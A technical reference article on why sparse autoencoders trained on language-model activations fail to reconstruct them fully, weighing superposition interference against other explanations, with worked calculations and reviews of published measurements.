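# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error: explanations other than superposition interference

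## What the error of a sparse autoencoder is, and what interference would add to it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can interpret. It approximates a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The sum never quite equals the original vector. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the missing variance "dark matter", and some of it may remain however large the SAE becomes. Superposition is one candidate explanation: a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, and an SAE may then mistake one feature for another. Overlap between features produces no error by itself, so how much superposition can explain depends on how it would lead to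 error.

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the activation $x$, which has $d$ dimensions. In the models that Engels and colleagues studied, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, $d$ is below 5,000.

What researchers hope to find in $x$ are features, variables that the network itself represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. The word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three candidates (any function of the input, any property that people can understand, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and work with the last of them, without much attachment to it. Most work on SAEs adds the assumption that features are linear. Each feature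 $i$ then has a direction, a vector $y_i$ of length one, and a coefficient $w_i$ that measures how strongly the feature is present on the current input, and the activation is the sum

$$x = \sum_i w_i\, y_i .$$

On any one input, nearly all the coefficients are zero. They can depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways, but only the last step, from coefficients to activation, has to be a sum.

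### The autoencoder and its error

An SAE has the form of such a sum. In the notation of Engels and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$h(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,h(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The first equation is the encoder. In a single pass, it multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The result $h(x)$ has $m$ entries, called latents, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The second equation is the decoder, which is linear. Each latent has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as its direction, and the decoder adds up these columns, each weighted by its latent's value. The set of columns is called the dictionary.

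Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a term $S$ that favours sparse codes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + S\big(h(x)\big) .$$

Three designs account for most of the SAEs in the literature on reconstruction error, and they differ in $\sigma$ and $S$.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $S$ is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values.
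- TopK: $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and there is no penalty.
- JumpReLU: $\sigma$ leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and $S$ is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty grows with the size of each latent's activation, whereas the JumpReLU penalty only counts how many latents are active. This count has no useful gradient, so training a JumpReLU SAE requires an approximate gradient for the thresholds. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a collection of JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smallest model.

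Latents are distinct from features. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents, but the features belong to the network under study, and nobody knows how many there are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The warning was that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

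The SAE error, or residual, is the vector $e(x) = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$. Its usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbb{E}\,x\rVert^2} .$$

The denominator is the variance of the activations, which is also the error of a reconstruction that always returns the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always returning the average. Many papers report the complement, $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$, as explained variance.

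An SAE's error depends on how sparse its code is, so an FVU is hard to interpret without the L0, the average number of latents active on one input. In a TopK SAE, L0 equals $k$ by construction; He and colleagues trained their SAEs towards L0 targets of 80 and 160. If hundreds or thousands of latents could be active at once, a wide dictionary could in principle reconstruct any activation exactly, but the code would explain nothing, because the dictionary could reconstruct an arbitrary vector in the same way.

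### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap of two unit vectors is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions whose pairwise overlap stays below a fixed small value grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a model uses this extra room to represent more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal.

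Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. One of their examples has five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, the trained network gives the two most important ones an axis each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. To read the features back, the network takes dot products with their directions, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the interference using the matrix of all dot products between feature directions, where strong compression produces substantial off-diagonal entries and the ReLU suppresses small ones.

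Interference occurs when feature directions overlap, so that one active feature looks like a number of other features, each slightly active. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition in which the directions overlap but a single decoder can still read each feature back to within a stated tolerance. Under that definition, features that interference has made unreadable are not in superposition, so superposition alone does not imply that a good enough decoder will fail.

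### Why overlap alone leaves no residual

Suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, that the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these directions, and that its latents take exactly the right coefficients. Then $\mathrm{SAE}(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i = x$, and the residual is zero whatever the angles between the directions are.

Now let the dictionary be right and the coefficients wrong, with the SAE assigning $\hat w_i$ where the truth is $w_i$. Writing $\delta_i = w_i - \hat w_i$ for the mistakes,

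$$e(x) = \sum_i \delta_i\, y_i, \qquad \lVert e(x)\rVert^2 = \sum_i \delta_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \delta_i \delta_j \,(y_i \cdot y_j) .$$

Overlap only multiplies products of mistakes in the weights, so it adds no error when there are no mistakes. This covers both ways interference can become error. The SAE can activate the right latents at the wrong strength, or it can activate the wrong latents, in which case some $\hat w_i$ is zero where $w_i$ is not and some other is positive where it should be zero.

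Overlap can also hide mistakes. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions and $n > d$, some combinations of nonzero $\delta_i$ always add up to the zero vector. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength $t$, the three dot products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$; a ReLU removes the negative ones and the reading is exact. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart. When all three features are active, an SAE with every latent switched off gets all three coefficients wrong but still reconstructs the zero vector with no residual.

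Much of the theory of superposition measures error in the coefficients, while FVU measures error in the activation. A small residual therefore doesn't show that the SAE found the features, and the residual may be small even when the features provably cannot be recovered.

### Crosstalk in a linear read-out

How do coefficients come to be misread? The simplest way to estimate the coefficient of feature $j$ is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's own direction. Substituting the sum for $x$, and using the fact that $y_j$ has length one, gives

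$$y_j \cdot x = \sum_i w_i\,(y_j \cdot y_i) = w_j + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i\,(y_i \cdot y_j) .$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is crosstalk, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with $y_j$. Shi and colleagues give a more general version, in which the read-out direction may differ from the feature direction and another term accounts for any part of the activation that is not a feature.

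Numbers for a worked example can come from a synthetic benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from features that they know because they chose them: 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on an average input and mean coefficients running from 5.0 for the commonest features down to 4.0 for the rarest. Take 4.5, the midpoint, for every active feature, and let the directions be random and the features independent. (The benchmark itself nudges the directions apart and adds correlations and hierarchies among features, so this is a simplification of it.)

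The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, so a typical overlap here is $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Each of the 33 other active features then contributes about $4.5 \times 0.036 \approx 0.16$ to the reading of feature $j$. If all 33 contributions had the same sign they would add up to 5.4, more than the signal. With random signs they mostly cancel, and their typical sum is

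$$\sqrt{33} \times 4.5 \times 0.036 \approx 0.93 ,$$

about a fifth of the true value of 4.5. As a share of the signal, crosstalk is roughly $\sqrt{(k-1)/d}$ for $k$ active features of equal size. In 2,000 dimensions the same 34 features would give 13 percent.

That expression does not include the total number of features, and a better arrangement of the directions would hardly reduce the interference. Shi and colleagues review a lower limit on the total squared overlap of any $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. For 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, the limit corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.035, and random directions come within three percent of that.

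The total does affect which latents become active. The 16,350 features absent from an input also have readings, which consist entirely of crosstalk and have a typical size of 0.95. Suppose a latent becomes active when its reading exceeds 2.25, half the true value. If the crosstalk follows a bell curve, about 140 absent features exceed this threshold, four times the number of features present. Raising the threshold to 3.5 reduces the false activations to about two, but about five of the 34 features present then fall below it.

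These two kinds of mistake produce quite different amounts of error. If an SAE activated exactly the right 34 latents but used the uncorrected dot products as coefficients, the residual would contain about 4.5 percent of the activation's squared length. Leaving out five of 34 equal features would raise that to about 15 percent. In this example, then, interference can do more damage by making the encoder select the wrong latents than by distorting their coefficients.

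A trained encoder doesn't have to use these plain dot products, because its rows can differ from the dictionary's directions. This freedom doesn't improve the linear step much on its own. Shi and colleagues review a bound for uncorrelated coefficients of equal variance, under which the best possible linear read-out accounts for at most a fraction $d/n$ of their variance, or 4.7 percent in the example. Most of the reduction in crosstalk comes from the thresholds. A negative bias in front of a ReLU also removes small crosstalk, but it subtracts the same amount from every true coefficient.

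A decoder that searches for the sparsest code consistent with $x$ can recover the coefficients far better than a single linear map can. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse vectors from few measurements, guarantee exact recovery for suitable directions once the number of dimensions is of the order of $k \ln(n/k)$. With $k = 34$ and $n = 16{,}384$, that expression is 210, which is below 768. The corresponding guarantee for a single linear map needs a number of dimensions of the order of $k^2 \ln n$, and $k^2$ alone is 1,156. Both formulas hide constant factors and cover the worst case, so the comparison only suggests that the true coefficients can still be recovered from activations like these, and that the one-pass encoder fails to recover them. This shortfall is usually called the amortisation gap.

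### A working definition of interference error

Determining how much of an SAE's error comes from interference requires a comparison case without interference. A natural one comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of an imagined, much larger network with the same features and no interference. Interference error is then the part of the SAE error that would vanish if the same features, with the same coefficients, had orthogonal directions in a large enough space. This is a working definition introduced in this reference.

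Suppose we replace every activation $x = \sum_i w_i y_i$ with $x' = \sum_i w_i u_i$, where the $u_i$ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and train an SAE of the same design, width and L0 on the new activations. The interference error is the FVU on $x$ minus the FVU on $x'$. The $u_i$ need at least $n$ dimensions, because more than $d$ features cannot all be orthogonal in $d$ dimensions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the worked example, the new space would have 16,384 dimensions instead of 768.

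Interference error differs from a similar quantity in the survey by Shi and colleagues, the "superposition benefit", because it uses the larger space. The survey compares a network's representation with the best orthogonal one of the same width, which has to drop all but $d$ of the features. Superposition benefit therefore measures what a network gains from superposition when dimensions are scarce, while interference error measures how much error the overlap adds to an SAE's reconstruction when every feature is kept.

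In the larger space, where the directions are orthogonal, the crosstalk sum is zero and $y_j \cdot x$ equals $w_j$ exactly. Several kinds of error would remain. An L1 penalty would still favor coefficients that are too small, and a dictionary with 4,096 latents would still lack most of 16,384 features. Errors that a one-pass encoder makes because of crosstalk would disappear, so they count as interference error under the definition. But a better algorithm for computing the code would also remove them, without changing the network. These errors require both overlapping directions and a weak encoder, so attributing them entirely to either would be arbitrary.

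Nobody can perform this replacement on a real language model, because it requires the true features. It is possible on synthetic data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran an experiment that comes close. They trained five SAE designs at an L0 of 25 and varied the number of dimensions of their benchmark from 256 to 1,536, which by the formula above lowers crosstalk from about 36 percent of the signal to 15 percent. For four of the designs, the SAE explained less variance when the features overlapped more, as the interference explanation predicts.

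The fifth design, a matching pursuit SAE, showed the opposite trend, explaining more variance as overlap increased, even though its latents matched the true features less well. This SAE selects its latents one at a time, each time taking the direction with the largest dot product with the part of the input not yet explained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it uses the overlap to improve its reconstruction. Interference error in the sense defined here can therefore be negative. The experiment also doesn't show how large the effect would be in other SAEs. All of the dictionaries had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and all of the codes were sparser than the true ones, so much of the error at every setting was unrelated to overlap.

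The amount of overlap in a real model is also uncertain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their standard setting, where a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour is about 0.15, is comparable to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If the real number of features is much smaller, the closest neighbours overlap less than in the benchmark, but only slightly, because the largest overlap grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

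### The other candidates

Engels and colleagues propose a model of the residual that shows where interference would sit. They allow the activation to contain a dense part that is not a sparse sum of directions, and they assume that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features. Up to a sign, the error is then

$$e(x) = \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i > m} w_i\, y_i .$$

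The last term contains the error from features for which the SAE has no latent. The middle term contains the errors the SAE makes on features it did learn, through wrong coefficients or slightly wrong directions. Interference belongs in the middle term, except where crosstalk during training keeps an SAE from learning a feature.

Five other causes could produce the same residual.

- **Shrunken coefficients:** a penalty on the size of the latents' values makes training settle on coefficients that are systematically too small, even when the right latents are active.
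- **Missing and dead latents:** a feature without a latent of its own goes into the residual whenever it is active, and latents that have stopped firing leave the dictionary narrower than its nominal width.
- **A weak encoder:** the dictionary may allow a much better sparse code than the one that a single matrix multiplication and a threshold can compute.
- **Features that are not single directions:** a feature whose values form a circle or another curve, as the days of the week seem to in some models, takes several latents to approximate.
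- **Dense signals:** a component that is present on most inputs, or that spreads over many directions at once, would use up more active latents than the sparsity limit allows, so the SAE leaves it out.

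## What has been measured about the error

The five causes may respond differently when an SAE gets more latents, so it is natural to start by measuring how the error changes with width. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. With the number of active latents $k$ fixed, the FVU fell as a power of the number of latents $n$. The fit improved substantially when they added a constant to the power law, which they call the irreducible loss.

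For GPT-4 they fitted width and sparsity together. Rearranged slightly, the result is

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085} .$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second depends only on $k$. At $k = 128$, the first term falls as $n^{-0.22}$ and the second is 0.18. With 16 million latents, the first term is 0.05, so the second makes up about three quarters of the fitted FVU of 0.23. Halving the first term would take 23 times as many latents.

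### What a fitted constant can show

Gao and colleagues write that they were initially unsure whether there should be a constant. They guess that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features. The extreme case is unstructured noise, such as Gaussian noise, which extra latents would barely help reconstruct.

The fit establishes that the error falls more slowly than a single power law allows over the widths they trained, but it doesn't establish a floor. The limit at infinite width is zero because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could have a latent in every direction and reconstruct everything. That limit is irrelevant in practice, because covering the directions of a $d$-dimensional space with $n$ points lowers the squared error only as about $n^{-2/d}$. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a thousandfold increase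 in width would then remove less than 2 percent of the squared error, so this term would look constant over any range of widths that anyone can train.

Rare features could also make part of the error look constant as the SAE gets wider. If the variance contributed by the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.02}$, an SAE that learns the $n$ most common features leaves an error proportional to $n^{-0.02}$. This error drops by only 13 percent when the width grows a thousandfold. Added to a steeper power law for another group of features, it would be very hard to distinguish from a constant, even though a wide enough SAE could learn all the features that cause it.

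The constant also isn't evidence for a particular cause, because it includes any error that stays the same as the dictionary grows, including both encoder crosstalk and noise. The fitted constant falls from 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.18 at $k = 128$, so allowing more active latents reduces this error slightly. That is only weak evidence about the cause, since most of the candidates are consistent with it.

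Interference explains a second trend in the same work less well. At $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. Larger models have more dimensions, so crosstalk should be weaker if the number of active features stays the same, but it probably doesn't. If larger models activate more features on each token, 32 latents leave more of them out, and those features also add to the crosstalk.

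### Predicting the error from the activation

A scaling curve reduces the error to one number for each SAE. Engels and colleagues instead tested how much of the error vectors a linear function of the activation could predict.

They studied Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, using the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope and the TopK SAEs of Llama Scope, a similar public suite. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Of the remaining 247,000 or so activations, they fitted their regressions on 150,000, which is enough to prevent overfitting with fewer than 5,000 dimensions, and tested them on the other 97,000.

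The simpler regression predicts the size of the error by finding one vector $a$ such that $a \cdot x$ approximates $\lVert e(x)\rVert^2$. Engels and colleagues report that the prediction explains 70 to 95 percent of the variance in $\lVert e(x)\rVert^2$ (its $R^2$). That range seems to describe most of the network, but not the first and last few layers. In their comparison across layers, $R^2$ starts low, climbs quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, and drops steeply at the end.

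It may seem odd that a linear function can predict a squared length at all. Suppose that the error is a sum of orthogonal feature directions, each of which is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. Now take $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$. Each feature present contributes $s_i \times s_i$ to the dot product $a \cdot x$, so the prediction is exact. With strengths that vary, it becomes approximate. For independent coefficients that follow a Poisson distribution with mean one, the correlation between prediction and squared length is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.90. (The paper prints 0.73, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

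Engels and colleagues take the high $R^2$ as a sign that the error consists mostly of sparse, nearly orthogonal features that the SAE has not learned yet. But a high $R^2$ doesn't require such features. If SAEs do badly on source code, for example, and the activation linearly encodes that the text is source code, then a probe can predict the size of the error whatever the error consists of. Some simple versions of this explanation fail. In Gemma 2 9B, token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss all predict the error's size much less well than the full activation does, except in the first few layers, where token identity does better. But none of these baselines captures the kind of text or its subject.

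The second regression fits a $d \times d$ matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ predicts the error vector $e(x)$ itself. Its $R^2$ ranges from 15 to 72 percent and falls as the SAE gets wider or denser. The predicted error has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas shrinkage alone would make the two parallel.

The regression splits the residual into two parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

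"Nonlinear" here means only that a linear map fails to predict this part of the error, not that the part contains features the network represents nonlinearly.

### The part that does not shrink with width

The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction. Apart from details of how one averages over dimensions,

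$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx (1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{FVU} .$$

The nonlinear FVU equals the total FVU multiplied by $1 - R^2$, so a change in either factor can change it as an SAE grows. In a hypothetical example, the total FVU falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while $R^2$ falls from 60 to 40 percent. The nonlinear FVU stays at 0.12, and the whole improvement is in the linear part.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layers for which Gemma Scope offers the most SAEs, the nonlinear FVU at a fixed L0 is roughly constant across widths that differ by orders of magnitude. Engels and colleagues also checked layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one. In those layers the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the width grew, although there are too few SAEs to establish a firm trend. A roughly constant nonlinear FVU has therefore been found only in two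 middle layers, and its value is lower at a higher L0.

For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, they extrapolated to wider SAEs at an L0 of about 60, using a horizontal line for the nonlinear error and a power law plus a constant for the total error. The total levels off above the horizontal line. If both trends continued, a very wide SAE would still leave both nonlinear error and some linear error that more width would not remove. The claim about linear error depends on another fitted constant, so it has all the weaknesses of the GPT-4 fit.

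The errors also recur on the same tokens across SAE widths. Engels and colleagues took pairs of layer-20 SAEs of different widths and predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a single constant. The predictions worked well for all pairs, though less well the further apart the widths were. When they split the errors of 100 tokens into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank with width on individual tokens, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same. Adding the size of the nonlinear error to the predictor explained up to 5 percent of the remaining variance.

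This makes it unlikely that the errors are mostly accidents of a particular training run. Something about certain activations makes them hard for SAEs of every width to reconstruct. The cause could be a dense component or a kind of feature that single latents fit badly. It could also be crosstalk, since a token with unusually many active features would produce more crosstalk in every encoder.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text, applied the same split to their error, and compared them with Gemma Scope across several widths and sparsity levels. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. The paper's interpretation is that Gemma Scope lacks many fine-grained clinical features, which a dictionary devoted to the domain has room for. On this reading, the linear error consists largely of missing features.

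### Whether the two parts differ in kind

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to find out whether their split separates two different things or just cuts one thing in half.

The first test repeated the size prediction separately on the linear and nonlinear error, using 329 SAEs. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly. It did well on the linear error and notably worse on the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of features.

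Two new SAEs were then trained on the error of an old one, one on the linear part of the error and the other on the nonlinear part. The old SAE had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, and the two parts of its error were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens of training, the SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54 and the one trained on nonlinear error about 0.59. The latents trained on linear error were also slightly easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then predicted from the explanation alone where the latent would fire, and it scored about 5 percentage points higher on the latents trained on linear error.

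Both differences go in the direction that Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small, and 0.54 is a poor result for an error that supposedly consists of learnable features. The comparison is also tilted from the start. A linear map turns a sum of features into another sum with the same coefficients, since

$$x = \sum_i w_i y_i \quad\text{implies}\quad Bx = \sum_i w_i\,(B y_i) .$$

If the activation is a sparse sum of features, the linear error is too, whether it contains missing features or scaled-down copies of features the SAE has already learned. The nonlinear error may not be a sparse sum. The linear error should therefore be easier for an SAE to reconstruct, even if no features were missing.

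In their last test, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts of the error, and measured how much of the model's lost predictive performance came back. Each part restored roughly as much as expected from its size, with perhaps a little extra for the linear error. The model therefore does not ignore the nonlinear error.

Some of the nonlinear error is related to earlier steps of the computation. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's output and the outputs of layer 20's attention and feedforward components. A linear regression on the outputs of SAEs trained on these components predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error. The layer-20 reconstruction predicted 50 percent, but Engels and colleagues warn that this is partly true by construction, because the reconstruction is one of the terms in the definition of the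 nonlinear error. Using a better algorithm to compute the codes left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged.

### The three-part model and its check

With their model of the residual as a dense part, an introduced part and missing features, Engels and colleagues try to say what the linear and nonlinear errors contain. Let the SAE learn directions $\hat y_i$ and assign coefficients $\hat w_i$ for the $m$ commonest features, whose true values are $y_i$ and $w_i$. The introduced part is then

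$$\mathrm{Introduced}(x) = \sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\big) .$$

The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, a slip with no consequences for its experiments.

They propose that the linear error consists mostly of the dense part and the missing features, and the nonlinear error mostly of the introduced part. This follows exactly if no linear function of the activation predicts any of the introduced error, and if the dense part and the missing features together occupy a subspace orthogonal to the features the SAE has learned, so that a linear map can isolate them. If the dense and introduced parts also stay about the same as the SAE grows, the model accounts for the flat nonlinear FVU and the persistence of hard tokens.

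Interference is a reason to doubt the first assumption. Suppose an encoder activates the right latents and sets each coefficient to the dot product $y_j \cdot x$. The error in each coefficient is then crosstalk from the other active features, and the resulting reconstruction error is a linear function of the activation as long as the same latents stay active. The set of active latents changes across inputs, so a single matrix can't capture all of this error, but it may capture some. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the general point that if part of the introduced error is linear, their method underestimates the introduced error and overestimates the dense part.

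Testing the model required activations with known components. A real SAE's reconstructions served as the activations, so the true features were that SAE's latents, and the reconstructions were passed through the SAE again. Masking latents in the dictionary simulated missing features, Gaussian noise added to the input simulated the dense part, and Gaussian noise added to the output simulated the introduced part. The two noise levels were then estimated from the linear and nonlinear errors, as the model prescribes.

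| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense part | Correlation with estimated introduced part |
|---|---|---|
| the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The estimates respond to the right kind of noise, but the correlation doesn't show that they are the right size. An estimate that was always twice the true value would correlate just as well. The simulated introduced error was also independent of the activation by design, so a linear map could not predict it. A real encoder's crosstalk errors are a function of the activation, and the check doesn't show how much of them a linear map would predict.

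### When missing features look like nonlinear error

The second assumption, that missing features are orthogonal to learned ones, is harder to justify under superposition. With many more features than dimensions, the learned features may span the whole space, leaving no direction orthogonal to all of them.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe a check that failed. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated SAEs of different widths by deleting some of the directions from the sum. They added no noise, so all of the error came from missing features, and under their model, a linear map should have recovered it. The variance explained by the reconstruction plus the linear estimate should have stayed on a straight line however many features were missing. Instead, it followed a parabola, with the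 least variance explained when an intermediate number of features was missing. They attribute this to random vectors being a poor stand-in for the features of language models.

A short calculation reproduces the parabola. Assume that the coefficients are uncorrelated and that there are enough random directions in each group for the variance of the learned features, and likewise that of the missing features, to spread evenly over all dimensions. Let the missing features carry a fraction $F$ of the total variance. The SAE makes no mistakes on the features it knows, so its FVU is $F$. Along any direction, the activation is the sum of a learned part and a missing part whose variances stand in the ratio $1-F$ to $F$. The best linear estimate of the missing part is $F$ times the sum, which gives

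$$R^2 = F, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = F(1-F) .$$

The nonlinear FVU is zero when the SAE misses none of the features or all of them, and largest when the total FVU, $F$, is one half. When $F$ is 0.2, the nonlinear FVU is 0.16, so four fifths of the error would look nonlinear even though it consists only of linear features that the SAE hasn't learned yet.

Superposition can make missing features look like nonlinear error, to an extent that depends on how much the learned and missing features overlap in real models. If the learned features have variance $a$ along some direction and the missing ones have variance $b$, a linear map that can treat that direction separately leaves a variance of $ab/(a+b)$ unexplained, which is small whenever either $a$ or $b$ is small. The successful check suggests that the overlap can be modest in practice, because its known features were also in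 superposition (about 16,000 latents in fewer than 5,000 dimensions) and the nonlinear part stayed flat when latents were missing. However, an SAE had found those latents, and the features it had not found may be far more numerous and more evenly spread.

The real measurements fit neither extreme. In the evenly spread case $R^2$ equals the FVU, $F$, so an $R^2$ of 70 percent would require an SAE that leaves 70 percent of the variance unexplained, which is a lot even for a very sparse one. Either missing features in Gemma 2 are partly separable from learned ones, or much of the linear error has some other source. The trend with width is only weak evidence against the evenly spread case, where the nonlinear FVU is $F(1-F)$. When $F$ is well below one half, $F(1-F)$ falls as the SAE improves, much as the measured nonlinear FVU does outside the middle layers. Close to one half it is nearly flat,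 with a value of 0.24 at both $F = 0.6$ and $F = 0.4$. The clinical SAEs of *Resurrecting the Salmon* have a smaller error, and a larger share of it is nonlinear, as $R^2 = F$ implies. Their result therefore doesn't show that the remaining error is free of missing features.

None of this nonlinear error would count as interference error under the working definition. If the same features had orthogonal directions in a larger space, the SAE would still lack the same ones and its FVU would still be $F$. The only difference is that a linear map could recover all of the error, so it would be classified as linear. Since crosstalk in the coefficients can also appear as linear error, the nonlinear FVU is neither an upper nor a lower bound on interference.

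### What the error does to the model's predictions

FVU weights each direction by its variance, which need not match how much the model uses that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in the extreme case where all activations lie along one direction, infinitely many different TopK SAEs with at least two active latents can reach zero error. A more direct test than FVU replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and compares the resulting next-token predictions with the original ones.

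How good an SAE's reconstructions look depends heavily on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the usual score was 98.2 percent. That score compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero, which harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much training compute a model with the same loss would have needed, which was 10 percent of GPT-4's.

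Among SAEs of one design with the same L0, the increase in the model's loss closely followed a power law in the reconstruction error. For the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than the other designs that Gao and colleagues tried, so the kind of error matters as well as its size.

In a 2024 study that Engels and colleagues discuss, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The gap also persisted when he replaced the activation of a single token, so it was not caused by correlated errors accumulating across tokens. Many reconstructions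 were about as harmful as a random vector, while others were much worse, and tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee called these errors pathological, but a random vector may be too weak a baseline. In a 768-dimensional space, a random step goes mostly in directions along which natural activations hardly vary, and changes in those directions may have little effect on the model. Follow-up studies by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim instead used a step in the direction of the difference between two real activations. According to Engels and colleagues, the gap between the effects of the errors and the baseline then disappears.

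SAE errors thus do about as much harm as other changes of the same size in directions that activations naturally take. This counts against the simplest version of the noise hypothesis. If the residual were Gaussian noise spread evenly over all dimensions, removing it would move the activation in a random direction, and the reconstructions should have done no more damage than Gurnee's random vectors. The result doesn't help separate interference from the other candidate explanations, because a missing feature and a wrong coefficient both produce errors along real feature directions.

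### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a case in which the error makes predictions better, whereas in all the results so far it has made them worse. They trained a single TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, taking each token's activation from a layer chosen for that token. To choose the layer, they computed at each of nine layers how strongly the log-probability of the next token depended on the activation (the dot product of the activation with the gradient), normalised these scores across layers, and picked the layer with the highest score.

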